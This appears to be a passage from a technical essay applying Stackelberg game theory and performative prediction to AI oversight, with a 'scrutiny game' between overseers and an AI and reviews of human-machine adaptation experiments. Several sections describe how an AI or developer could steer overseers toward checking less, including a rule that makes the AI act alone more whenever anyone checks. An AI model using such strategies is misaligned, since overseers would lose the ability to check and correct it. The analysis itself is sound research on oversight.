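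$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(\mu_{t,1}, \theta_t) + \dots + R(\mu_{t,\tau}, \theta_t)\right] \to \min_\mu R(\mu, \theta_t)$ as $\tau \to \infty$, (A1)

where $\mu_{t,j}$ is the people's behaviour after their $j$-th update in epoch $t$.

With a reactive decision-maker, it has to hold across $T$ epochs, against a model that changes in response:

$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(\mu_1, \theta_R(\mu_1)) + \dots + R(\mu_T, \theta_R(\mu_T))\right] \to \min_\mu R(\mu, \theta_R(\mu))$ as $T \to \infty$. (A2)

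Here $\theta_R(\mu)$ is the model that the decision-maker produces in reaction to $\mu$. Condition A1 compares the people's behaviour with alternatives while holding the model fixed, but A2 pairs each alternative with the model that the decision-maker would have produced in reaction to it.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) calls the gap that vanishes under A2 "policy regret", and argues that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the other side reacts. In the scrutiny game, an overseer at the Nash equilibrium has no ordinary regret, because $s = 1/2$ is her best response to $a = 1/2$. But her cost there is 0.375 per epoch, and she could lower it to 0.333 by holding scrutiny at 2/3 and letting the AI adapt, so her policy regret is 0.042 per epoch. At $s = 2/3$ she has no policy regret, but her ordinary regret is 0.056, because she could cut her cost to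 0.278 by checking less if the AI's behaviour stayed at $a = 1/3$. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether eliminating policy regret also eliminates ordinary regret, and in this game it doesn't. So A2 already assumes much of what makes the slower side a leader.

### When the decision-maker is slower

A proactive decision-maker usually can't calculate how people will react, so Zrnic and colleagues give it a method that needs no derivatives:

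$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - \frac{\eta_t\, d\, \ell_t}{\delta}\,u_t$.

The decision-maker has $d$ baseline settings, $\phi_t$. In each epoch it picks a random direction $u_t$, deploys the baseline plus a nudge of size $\delta$ in that direction, and measures its loss $\ell_t$ given the people's average behaviour over the epoch. It then moves the baseline opposite to $u_t$, by an amount proportional to the loss and to a step size $\eta_t$. The baseline moves further after a high loss than after a low one, so on average it moves toward lower loss.

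They prove that as the epochs become very long, the decision-maker's total excess loss over $T$ epochs, compared with its own leader-follower optimum, is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$. The average excess therefore shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}/T^{1/4}$. The result assumes that people satisfy A1, that losses are bounded and change smoothly, and that the decision-maker's loss is still convex (bowl-shaped) once it includes people's reactions.

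Halving the bound takes 16 times as many epochs. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of settings, $d$. For an overseer with one setting, $\sqrt{d}$ is 1. For a developer tuning a billion weights, it is about 31,600, and $\sqrt{d}/T^{1/4}$ would fall to 1 only after $10^{18}$ epochs. On the AI side, then, the guarantee is useful only to a developer tuning a few settings, such as how readily the system asks for approval.

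Zrnic and colleagues also state that the epochs need not keep getting longer. Suppose people adapt by small gradient steps of size $\eta_\mu$, and their loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the slope must be steep wherever the loss is far above its minimum. If $\gamma$ measures this steepness and $\beta$ is the largest curvature, the same order of regret holds for any constant epoch length

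$\tau > \log(\beta/\gamma)\,/\,\log(1/(1 - \gamma\eta_\mu))$.

If $\beta$ is ten times $\gamma$ and people take steps of half the maximum size, this works out to 45 updates. The argument relies on people starting each epoch where they finished the last one. If they started afresh each time, the extra regret would grow in proportion to $T$.

The scrutiny game suggests that this result is too strong. There $\beta = \gamma$, so any epoch length should be enough. But suppose the overseer leads and the AI closes a tenth of the gap to its best response at each update. When she tries a new level of scrutiny, her measured cost includes only the part of the AI's reaction that happens within the epoch. She then settles where an overseer who counts that fraction of the reaction would settle:

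| AI updates per epoch | Share of the reaction she measures | Scrutiny where she settles | Her cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.524 | 0.364 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.603 | 0.339 |
| 22 | 90% | 0.655 | 0.334 |
| 44 | 99% | 0.666 | 0.333 |

With one update per epoch, the overseer ends up close to Nash however many epochs pass. The proof appears to account for the slow drift of the baseline but to omit the random nudge, which changes every epoch. Because the method divides the measured loss by the size of the nudge, even a small nudge matters. The omission does little harm if the epochs are long. At 44 updates per epoch, the overseer is within 0.001 of the overseer-led outcome, and Zrnic and colleagues used 100 or 200 in their simulations.

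### When the decision-maker is faster

A reactive decision-maker has time to reach its best response to the people's current behaviour before they change it again. Zrnic and colleagues show that, in the limit of very long epochs, the people's total loss equals what it would be in a game where they lead, however well or badly they choose.

If the people also satisfy A2, and small changes in the history cause only small changes in their next action, both sides' average losses converge to those of the equilibrium in which the people lead. The proof takes the epoch length to infinity before the number of epochs, so the decision-maker has already settled at every step.

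The simulations used a logistic regression classifier trained on 100 data points and ran for 50,000 epochs. The slower side used the derivative-free method and the faster side used ordinary gradient descent. Average losses moved toward their values at the equilibrium where the slower side leads, and in some settings both sides did better when the people led.

### From applicants to overseers

The theorems concern two players with two loss functions, so we can replace the decision-maker with the developer and its model, and the people being classified with the overseers. If the developer retrains the model faster than the overseers change, the model would follow them. In the scrutiny game, this leads to $s = 2/3$ and $a = 1/3$ if the overseers learn from the AI's reactions. If the developer rarely retrains the model, the model could lead, which gives $s = a = 1/3$. In *Effect of Adaptation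 Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), the human emerged as the leader, which gives some support for the first case.

But a loan applicant wants the loan and finds out whether the bank granted it, while an overseer may be checking work on someone else's behalf and never learn what she missed. The bank also observes applicants' features directly, whereas a developer with only a log of approvals may be adapting to approval rates when what matters is how closely the overseer checks.

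The word "overseer" can also cover several people with different roles. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes training on human feedback as a leader-follower game inside the developer's process, in which the designer who chooses the reward model leads and the training algorithm follows. A user who clicks "approve" supplies data to this process but does not lead it, so an AI might follow its designer closely while barely responding to any particular user.

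With these roles in place, the claim that the slower side leads, in the sense of reaching the outcome that is best for a leader, depends on four premises:

- The fast side settles before the slow side moves again.
- The slow side judges its choices by results that include the fast side's reaction.
- The slow side experiments.
- The slow side's objective stays the same for long enough to learn from those experiments.

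### Does the fast side settle?

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) gives a precise version of the first premise. If the other side's behaviour depends only on your last $m$ policies, its response stops changing once you have kept one policy for $m$ rounds.

For a model trained on logs, $m$ depends on how far back the log goes. If a developer trains on the last six months of approvals, an overseer who starts checking more has to keep it up for six months before the training data reflect only her new behaviour. Retraining every week would not shorten this, so a developer can update often and still adapt slowly.

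Overseers also remember how earlier models behaved, so a team that one model let down might keep checking heavily after the developer has fixed the fault. *Responding to Promises* (2024) studies followers who react to the leader's past moves as well as its current one, so they may not play a best response while the leader keeps changing. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) models a population whose response depends on its current state as well as on the deployed model, and in which some groups respond more slowly than others. It proves that retraining still converges under certain conditions, to a point near the optimal model. Memory and uneven adaptation therefore don't necessarily prevent the fast side from settling.

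Inert overseers are a bigger problem for the claim that a rarely retrained AI leads, because the AI can't lead someone who doesn't react. If an overseer checks 20% of the work whatever the AI does, the AI's best choice is $a = 0.8$ whichever side moves first. Overseers who react imperfectly are less of a problem. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) model several AI developers who each commit to a model by fixing its weights and deploying it before a user responds. In one version, the user makes better choices more often than worse ones but doesn't always make the best one. She still does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model if a weighted mix of the developers' goals comes close to her own and the aligned model could have taught her roughly what each option is worth. A leader-follower analysis can therefore hold even when the follower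 is somewhat irrational, although this result relies on competition between several leaders.

The fast side may also hold back on purpose. A programmer who knows that her rejections will shape the next model might reject an acceptable suggestion to steer it. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study followers who accept a loss now to mislead a leader who is learning from them. Their remedy is for the leader to act on feedback only after a delay of $D$ rounds. If the follower values each future round at $\gamma$ times the one before, its choices are then within

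$\varepsilon = \gamma^D/(1 - \gamma)$

of a best response, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. Getting $\varepsilon$ below 0.01 takes 8 rounds when $\gamma = 0.5$ and 66 rounds when $\gamma = 0.9$. Slowness therefore helps a leader in a second way, by making manipulation less worthwhile, though the leader also learns from older information.

### Does the slow side measure the reaction?

Ordinary retraining on logged data doesn't satisfy the second premise, even though the log records how people reacted to the last model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces itself, while a performatively stable model fits the data it produces better than any other model would fit that same data. Retraining finds stable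 models because it fits each new model to data that the previous one produced.

In one example, a coin's bias depends partly on the prediction. The data's underlying slope is $\mu$, and a model with slope $\theta$ adds $\varepsilon\theta$ to it. With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, a model fitted before any feedback has slope 0.2. Retraining moves the slope to 0.24, then 0.248, and it converges to the stable value, $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$. The optimum is higher, at $\mu/(1 - 2\varepsilon) \approx 0.33$, because a model with a steeper slope makes the coin easier to predict. Retraining misses this optimum because each round fits the model to the current data without accounting for how a steeper slope would change that data. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) concludes more generally that retraining is not a reliable way to find the optimum.

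In the scrutiny game, the stable point is the Nash equilibrium. A developer who retrains rarely but fits each model to the scrutiny in the last log doesn't reach the AI-led outcome, and may not even reach Nash. According to a later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), the data's sensitivity to the model must be less than $\gamma/\beta$ for retraining to converge. In the scrutiny game the sensitivity and the ratio both equal 1, so full retraining never settles. To lead, the developer would have to choose between versions based on how they perform after overseers have adapted to them.

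Either side can make itself the slower one by holding each choice for a block of rounds. Policy regret measures how much better a learner could have done with a different fixed choice, counting how the opponent would have reacted to it. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* proves that no learning method can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent that reacts. If the opponent's memory is limited, though, a learner can treat each block as one trial. A method whose ordinary regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ then has policy regret that grows like $T^{2/3}$, so it learns more slowly.

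Blocks don't help a large group of uncoordinated overseers. Suppose $N$ overseers use the same model, and it responds to their average scrutiny. If one of them raises her scrutiny by one unit, the AI's unchecked action falls by only $1/N$. Even if she measures this perfectly, she and the others settle at

$s = (1 + 1/N)/(2 + 1/N)$,

which is 2/3 for one overseer, 0.524 for ten and 0.502 for a hundred. Each of them pays for her own checking while everyone benefits from the AI's caution, so together they stay near Nash. In the model of Zrnic and colleagues this problem does not arise, because condition A2 applies to the people's behaviour as a whole, as if they were a single learner.

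*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models many lenders and many applicants, with strategies spreading when they earn more than average. Lenders can be moderate or strict, and unqualified applicants can fake their information or improve. When most applicants are qualified, there are two stable outcomes. In one, lenders are strict and qualified applicants have to spend resources to prove they qualify. In the other, lenders are moderate and fakers get through, which is the outcome lenders like least. As in the scrutiny game, relative speed doesn't change what these outcomes are, but it affects which one the system reaches. When lenders adapt five times as fast as applicants instead of equally fast, the share of starting points that lead to the lenders' least preferred outcome rises from 30% to 52%.

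Couto and colleagues note that this doesn't entirely agree with Zrnic and colleagues, and suggest that the difference may come from having many decision-makers. It may also come from lenders in this model copying whatever pays now, so that nobody learns from eventual results.

Coordination would restore some of the overseers' influence. *Sync or Sink* (2025) studies groups who deliberately change a model's training data. A group that supplied 0.25% of the data with 10% noise in its efforts had more effect than one twice as large with 40% noise. A smaller group of overseers who follow a common rule could therefore influence a model more than a larger group who each check in their own way.

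### Does the slow side experiment?

The AI still adapts to an overseer who never changes her scrutiny, because that result doesn't depend on her behaving rationally. But nothing moves her toward the overseer-led equilibrium, so she doesn't get the benefits of leading. If she always checks 20% of the work, the AI acts alone 80% of the time and her cost is 0.66, compared with 0.375 at Nash.

The kind of experiment also matters, because comparing teams that share a model reveals only the direct effect of scrutiny. The model's reaction is the same for every team. Suppose one team checks 60% of the AI's work and another 40%, while both use a model that has adapted to the average. The AI acts alone half the time with both teams, so each team's cost is 0.380, and a third team that checks 50% does slightly better at 0.375. This comparison makes Nash look like the best policy, but if the whole organisation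 moved to 60% and waited for the AI to adapt, its cost would be 0.340. To measure the model's reaction, the organisation has to compare different periods, or give each team a model trained only on that team's feedback.

An overseer who tried policies one after another, changing once a week, would need about 960 years to get through the 50,000 epochs that Zrnic and colleagues simulated. Their simulation used a crude general-purpose method, and an overseer with one setting to adjust and some idea of how the AI behaves would probably need far fewer trials. Still, she probably couldn't rely on random variation to find her optimum.

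### Does the objective stay the same?

Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data both times. Zrnic and colleagues similarly keep both loss functions fixed. But in human oversight, workloads change and the AI takes on new tasks, and either can make checking more or less burdensome. If the burden of reviewing in the scrutiny game doubled from $s^2/2$ to $s^2$, the best scrutiny for an overseer who leads would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, and an overseer still acting on last year's experiments would check too much.

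This is in tension with the first premise, because longer epochs give the fast side more time to settle but also give the slow side's circumstances more time to change. Haghtalab and colleagues partly address this by letting the follower's payoff vary randomly from round to round, which the leader can average over. A steady trend would be harder to handle, because old trials would all be wrong in the same direction.

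### Rules set by an institution

An institution can lead without meeting all of these premises, because it can commit to a rule in advance. Haghtalab and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that sets its rules for what triggers an audit before anyone files a return. A hospital or regulator could likewise require a fixed level of review for AI-assisted work. That rule would coordinate the overseers, and it wouldn't change when individual reviewers felt they were checking too much.

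The rule also doesn't have to be exactly right. In the scrutiny game, any fixed level of scrutiny between 1/2 and 5/6 leaves the overseers better off than the Nash equilibrium would, once the AI has adapted. A fixed level outside that range leaves them worse off. An institution with a rough idea of how the AI responds could therefore do better than Nash without running any experiments. Overseers must also follow the rule in practice, because the AI will adapt to how much they check, whatever they claim.

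Developers can also commit, by deploying a model with fixed weights, which is the commitment Collina and colleagues have in mind. When both sides commit, the side whose commitment lasts longer is more likely to lead. Zrnic and colleagues avoid this contest by fixing the people's speed, but they point out that if both sides chose their own speed and both wanted to lead, each would have a reason to update more slowly than the other. In the extreme, the two sides might never adapt to each other.

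## Experiments with people, machines and firms that adapt at different speeds

The last two sections predict that a person who learns by trial and error will end up leading a machine that adapts quickly, but will play Nash against one that adapts slowly. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) at the University of Washington tested this in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. People recruited online played a simple game against a machine that learned in three different ways. The results support the prediction, but they also show that a machine can take control without reacting any more slowly if it learns in a different way.

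### A game played with a cursor

Each participant moved a cursor from side to side, which set a number $h$ between −1 and 1. The machine set a number $m$, which the participant couldn't see. A bar on the screen showed the participant's current cost, and the only instruction was to keep the bar as small as possible. The human's and machine's costs were

$c_H = \frac{1}{2}h^2 + \frac{7}{30}m^2 - \frac{1}{3}hm + \frac{2}{15}h - \frac{22}{75}m + \frac{12}{125}$, and $c_M = \frac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm$.

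The person's best response to a fixed $m$ is $h = m/3 - 2/15$, and the machine's best response to a fixed $h$ is $m = h$. Chasnov and colleagues chose the numbers so that each possible outcome of the game would be in a different place. The costs in this table follow from the two formulas:

| Outcome | $h$ | $m$ | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
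| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The machine is equally well off at the Nash and human-led outcomes, while the human's cost is 44% lower when she leads.

Each of the three experiments had its own 20 participants, who earned $2 for 10 to 14 minutes of play. The program mirrored the controls at random between trials so that people couldn't memorise where the bar was shortest.

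### Seven machine speeds

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent on its own cost, treating the person's current position as fixed. With these costs, its rule was

$m_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,m_t + \alpha\,h_t$,

which it applied 60 times a second. Its action was therefore a running average of the person's recent positions, and $\alpha$ set how quickly it forgot the older ones. Chasnov and colleagues tested rates of 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each participant played every rate twice, in random order, for 40 seconds at a time.

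As the machine adapted faster, play moved from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led equilibrium. At rate 0, people's actions were statistically indistinguishable from Nash ($t = 1.3$, $P = 0.20$) but differed significantly from the human-led equilibrium ($t = -26.9$). At rate 1, their actions differed significantly from Nash ($t = 21.2$) but were statistically indistinguishable from the human-led equilibrium ($t = -0.7$, $P = 0.49$).

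Nobody had to anticipate anything to get this result. At rate 1 the machine matches the person's position within a sixtieth of a second, so $m$ equals $h$ and the bar shows

$c_H(h, h) = \frac{2}{5}h^2 - \frac{4}{25}h + \frac{12}{125}$,

which is smallest at $h = 0.2$. A participant who slides the cursor until the bar stops shrinking has found the best position for a leader, even if she doesn't know that anything is reacting to her.

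Chasnov and colleagues note that the shift would not have occurred if the human had also used gradient descent, because changing the speeds of two such learners does not change their resting points. The participants instead judged their moves by the bar, which also reflected whatever the machine had done in the meantime. The simulated person in the researchers' model of the experiment does the same.

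The machine's speed could affect where such a person settles. If she judges each change after one second, and the machine has completed a fraction $k$ of its reaction by then, she settles at $h = (22k - 10)/(10k + 50)$. The one-second delay is an assumption, and the positions below are predictions based on it, not measurements.

| Machine's rate $\alpha$ | Share of reaction after one second | Where she settles |
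|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 17% | −0.12 |
| 0.01 | 45% | 0.00 |
| 0.03 | 84% | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | over 99% | 0.20 |

Most of the change happens over a tenfold range of speeds, where the machine's reaction time is close to the person's measurement window. Speeding up a machine that already reacts well within that window makes little difference.

The result at rate 0 is weaker evidence than it appears. A machine with a rate of 0 doesn't adapt, and Chasnov and colleagues fixed its action at −0.2, the machine's part of the Nash equilibrium. The person's best response to −0.2 is −0.2, so the experiment could hardly have ended anywhere else. If they had frozen the machine at 0.2, the person's best response would have been about −0.07, and if they had frozen it at 0.7, the person would have reached their own optimum, with a cost of zero. A frozen machine leads to the Nash equilibrium only if its designer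 freezes it at the Nash action. Otherwise the person adapts to the designer's commitment, as an overseer does with a deployed model whose weights don't change.

The slowest machine that adapted, at rate 0.003, is the fairer test of the prediction. It started from a random position and closed about 83% of the gap to a stationary cursor in ten seconds, so it had time to move away from its starting point. Chasnov and colleagues plot its results against the Nash equilibrium, but their table of exact test statistics covers only the frozen machine and the fastest one. The evidence for Nash play against slowly adapting machines therefore comes mostly from the trend across the intermediate speeds.

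When Chasnov and colleagues repeated the experiment with costs that weren't quadratic, play again moved from Nash toward the human-led equilibrium, so the trend doesn't depend on the costs being quadratic.

### When the person can see more

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* extended the test to games in which the person, the AI or both controlled two numbers. It used five AI adaptation speeds, with 30 people in each version of the game. The AI was again frozen at its Nash action at speed zero, but at every other speed it started away from both equilibria. Outcomes moved toward the Nash equilibrium when the AI adapted slowly and toward the human-led equilibrium when it adapted quickly. People's costs fell as the AI adapted faster, while the AI's cost stayed roughly constant.

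The study also varied what people could see. In one version, a circle grew and shrank with the person's current cost. In the other, a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor showed what the cost would be at nearby positions if the AI stayed where it was. Showing people the grid moved outcomes back toward Nash.

This makes sense if the display determines which derivative people follow. A single number that changes over time includes the AI's reaction, because the AI reacts before the person reads the number, whereas a map of nearby options leaves the reaction out. People with more information about their present situation could therefore do worse than people who had to learn by trial and error. For an overseer, the equivalent might be a dashboard that uses the AI's current error rate to estimate how much time she would save by checking less. The estimate could be accurate today and still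 mislead her about what will happen once the AI has adapted.

The sampling rate is another possible explanation. The program recorded 60 samples a second with the circle but only 24 with the grid. If the AI updated once per sample, as the published algorithm suggests, it adapted 2.5 times more slowly with the grid at the same nominal rate, which would also push play toward Nash. This shouldn't matter much at the fastest rate, where the AI jumps straight to its best response at every update.

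Isa (2024) reports the same shift in a simulation where one player controlled 64 numbers and the other 128, which extends the mathematics to larger problems. The human player was simulated and estimated gradients from several trial points, so the result doesn't show whether people could learn to lead in a game that size.

### A machine that estimates the person's reaction

In their second experiment, Chasnov and colleagues gave the machine a policy, meaning a rule that set its action as a function of the person's. It began with $m = h$, the same rule that the fastest machine had followed. Trials came in pairs. In the second trial of each pair, the machine added a small constant to its rule, and then compared the person's typical positions in the two trials:

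$L_H = \dfrac{h' - h}{m' - m}$.

This is the machine's estimate, or conjecture, of how far the person moves when the machine moves by one unit. The machine then adopted its best rule if that estimate were correct, $m = L_M h$ with $L_M = (1 - 2L_H)/(1 - L_H)$, and started the next pair.

The new rule changed how the person responded, which changed the machine's next estimate. In theory the machine's slope rises from 1 to 1.17, then 1.26, and levels off at about 1.35, with the remaining distance to that value roughly halving each time. The end point is a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each side makes its best choice given its belief about how the other will react, and both beliefs are correct. In a Nash equilibrium neither side expects a reaction, and in a leader-follower equilibrium only the leader does.

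After ten rounds, people's and machines' policies were close to this equilibrium and significantly different from the human-led one. Their actions moved only part of the way toward it and still differed significantly from both equilibria. For example, the human's final action differed from the human-led equilibrium ($t = 4.9$) and from the new one ($t = -2.6$).

According to the two cost formulas, the shift lowered the person's cost and more than doubled the machine's, compared with when the machine was the follower. The machine's estimates of people's reactions were accurate in every round, but each estimate described only how people responded to its current rule. Its updates did not account for people responding differently once the rule changed.

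The same thing happens in the scrutiny game. If the overseer and the AI side each correctly predict how the other will react, they settle at about $s = 0.55$ and $a = 0.28$. The overseer's cost is 0.276, slightly less than in the AI-led outcome, which had been her best so far. The AI's payoff is 0.085, down from 0.125 at Nash. So a developer doesn't necessarily gain by modeling overseers accurately.

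### A machine that learns from its own results

The machine in the third experiment adjusted its rule without estimating anything about the person. It played $m = Lh$ in one trial and a slightly steeper rule in the next, compared its costs in the two trials, and moved the slope $L$ in whichever direction had lowered them.

To see where this leads, substitute the rule into the human's cost:

$c_H(h, Lh) = \left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{L}{3} + \frac{7L^2}{30}\right)h^2 + \left(\frac{2}{15} - \frac{22L}{75}\right)h + \frac{12}{125}$.

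The second bracket is zero when $L = 5/11$. Given the machine's rule, the person's cost is then smallest at $h = 0$. The rule also gives $m = 0$ there, so by minimizing her own cost the person brings the machine to its optimum.

Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. In an ordinary leader-follower game, the leader commits to an action. Here the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower's action, which gives it more control. If the machine in this game could only commit to a fixed action, its best choice would be $m = -0.08$, which would lower its cost from 0.020 at Nash to 0.016. With a rule, it can lower its cost to zero.

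Over ten rounds, play moved from the human-led equilibrium toward the machine's optimum. The final slope still differed significantly from 5/11, but Chasnov and colleagues report that people's final actions and the machine's final cost did not differ significantly from the predicted values. These last results were borderline, with P-values of about 0.07, and the test statistics appear to come from about 10 data points, although the paper reports 20 participants. With 20, the same $t$ of 2.1 would give a P-value just below 0.05, and people's final actions would differ significantly from the machine's optimum. The direction and size of the shift are much clearer than whether it was complete. Chasnov and colleagues also repeated the experiment with nine different locations for the machine's optimum, and play shifted toward the optimum each time.

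Chasnov and colleagues describe this outcome as being at the human's expense. That is true relative to the human-led equilibrium where play started, since her cost rises from 0.080 to 0.096. But her cost at Nash would be 0.144, so a person can be steered to someone else's preferred outcome and still be better off than if neither side had led.

### Why the learning method can outweigh speed

The machine in this last experiment reacted to the cursor as quickly as the fastest machine in the first one and started with the same rule. The person stopped leading because the machine revised its rule according to its results, so reaction speed alone does not decide who leads.

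The machine that estimated reactions and the machine that measured its own costs are a clearer comparison, because their speeds were the same. Both reacted immediately within a trial and revised their rules after every pair of 20-second trials. The machine that estimated reactions ended up with more than twice its starting cost, and the one that measured its own costs ended up with almost none.

Speed still matters in a different way, because each machine reacted to the cursor quickly but revised its rule only every 40 seconds. The person adjusted to each rule within a trial, so she adapted faster than the rule changed. The machine that measured its costs met all four conditions for leading from the previous section: people settled before it changed its rule, its costs included their reaction, it experimented, and its objective stayed the same. The machine that estimated reactions revised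 its rule just as slowly, but it didn't judge its rules by their results.

A deployed AI model likewise responds to an overseer within seconds, but the weights that determine its responses may not change for weeks. The speed of its responses is therefore weak evidence of which side leads.

Rules also help overseers. In the scrutiny game, suppose an overseer checks nothing while the AI asks about everything, but checks everything if it ever acts alone. Under full scrutiny the AI's payoff is $-a^2/2$, so its best choice is $a = 0$. The overseer never has to carry out the threat, and her loss is zero, compared with 0.333 if she commits to a fixed level of scrutiny. This assumes that she can see how often the AI acts alone without checking its work, and that the AI's training included enough of her reactions for it to adapt to the rule.

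The AI side could similarly lead with a rule: act alone half the time if nobody checks, and all the time if anyone does. The overseer then can't do better than leave the AI unchecked. Her cost is 0.5, which is worse than at Nash, and the AI's payoff is three times its Nash value. In the original game, both leader-follower outcomes left her better off than at Nash. Ordinary training probably wouldn't produce the AI's rule, because it would have to reward the AI for acting alone more when people correct it more.

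Chasnov and colleagues note that people could in principle reason about rules too, that the machine could then go a level higher, and so on without end. They didn't see this in their experiments, and suggest that limited computing resources on both sides may be why.

### The same technique in the person's interest

A machine that experiments with its rule can help the person. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, designed a machine that finds the outcome the person wants without being told what it is. Both share the cost $\frac{1}{2}h^2 + \frac{1}{2}m^2$, which the person can see, but the machine observes only the actions.

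Its method uses two kinds of trial. In one, the machine holds still at its current estimate of the best $m$ and records the position the person chooses as best for her. In the other, the machine moves along with her, so that $m = h - \hat{h} + \hat{m}$, where $\hat{h}$ and $\hat{m}$ are its current estimates. She can now pull the machine toward where she wants it by moving herself, but because her own movement is also penalized, she pulls it only halfway. The machine takes its final position as its new estimate and repeats the process, so in theory its error halves with every round and falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten.

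Isa and colleagues tested the simplest version on 80 people, with ten starting at each of eight points around the optimum, and the versions with more dimensions on 20 people each. In every version, the machine's estimates converged to the optimum and closely matched the simulations. Isa and colleagues say the main limitation is that the experimenters chose the cost and showed it to participants. They propose testing the algorithm next on devices that help people walk, since people are known to minimise the energy they use when walking, and researchers can measure that energy.

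Neural interfaces are another candidate for these experiments. In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri (2024) studies devices in which a decoder turns a user's biological signals into commands. The user learns to control the decoder while it learns to interpret the user's signals. By setting the decoder's learning rate, a designer also sets how fast it adapts relative to the user.

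### From cursors to oversight

These experiments are good evidence that people can become leaders without understanding the game, and that a machine can steer people without a model of what they want. Unlike the theoretical results, both findings are based on real people, whose behaviour the researchers didn't program.

The tasks also made learning unusually easy, because participants saw their costs continuously and within a fraction of a second. An overseer who misses a fault may hear about it months later or never, but she notices the effort of checking immediately. Her experience may therefore be closer to that of the participants who saw the grid of dots, who ended up nearer to the Nash outcome. The experimenters also fixed each participant's goal in advance, whereas overseers must decide for themselves how much a missed fault matters.

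The timescales also differ greatly. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a study of robots that help people move, a representative participant's estimated cost settled in about 20 seconds. Trust in an AI system and habits of checking probably take much longer to change, and we can't work out how long from Chasnov and colleagues' 40-second trials. The ratio between the AI's reaction time and the overseer's measurement window does carry over. If a developer retrains every three months and an overseer judges a new checking policy after a week, the overseer is in the same position as someone facing the slowest machine.

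The outcome may also depend on whether the two sides are separate people. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, linked pairs of people through physical tasks modelled on the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling contest. The pairs mostly ended at Nash, as one would expect from two learners of similar speed who each respond to the other. People who played both sides, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution, which is better for both sides.

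### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

Outside the laboratory, Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs at five large online retailers in the United States. Some retailers updated prices weekly, some daily, and some within an hour, and some used software that reacts automatically to rivals. The faster retailers reacted to price changes by slower ones.

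Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells $1 - p + q/2$ units, where $p$ is its own price and $q$ is its rival's. If each takes the other's price as given, both charge the Nash price of 0.667. Now suppose one shop changes its price rarely and the other always adjusts to it. The slow shop knows that if it raises its price, its rival will charge more too. In leader-follower theory, the slow shop therefore charges 0.714 and the fast shop charges 0.679. Both prices are above the Nash price, and the slow shop's is about 5% higher than the fast shop's.

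The retailers' prices show this pattern, with larger gaps. According to *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, the retailer that updated daily charged 10% more for the same products than the fastest retailer, and those that updated weekly charged about 30% more. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown point out that a fast algorithm can look competitive because the firm using it has lower prices, even though the algorithm may be raising prices for everyone.

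These price gaps can't be attributed to speed alone. There are only five retailers, and they could also differ in costs, delivery, or how much their customers compare prices. A retailer whose customers rarely compare prices might charge more and have little reason to update often. So although slower retailers charge more, the data don't show what would happen if one of them sped up.

The fast retailers also differ from the slow ones in how they set prices. In Brown and MacKay's model, firms choose algorithms that set a price as a function of rivals' prices, much as the machine in the cursor game chose a rule for responding to the person. Even simple rules of this kind can raise prices in the model above the level of ordinary simultaneous competition. A slow retailer that faces a fast rival leads in that it rarely changes its price, but it also follows, because it has to choose that price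 in light of the rival's rule. An organisation that reviews its oversight policy once a year may be in a similar position if its AI supplier revises its product every week using a fixed training procedure.

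## What offline training can learn about its overseers

A developer's training procedure determines how much of its overseers' behaviour the next model takes into account. If the training log covers a single level of scrutiny, training finds the best response to that level, and the AI follows its overseers' past behaviour. If the log shows how scrutiny changed after the AI behaved in different ways, training can learn how overseers react and move toward the AI-led outcome. A developer can also train many candidates, deploy them for a while, and keep those that do best. This selection can account for the overseers' reaction even when none of the training runs does.

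### Fitting a snapshot of past scrutiny

Suppose overseers checked 20% of the AI's work throughout the logged period. Every record in the scrutiny game then has $s = 0.2$, so training sets $a = 1 - s = 0.8$ and the developer expects a payoff of 0.32. Nothing in the log shows that overseers check more when the AI acts alone more. If they respond to the new model with $s = 0.8$, the developer's payoff falls to −0.16. Testing the model on held-out records wouldn't reveal the problem, because those records come from the same period.

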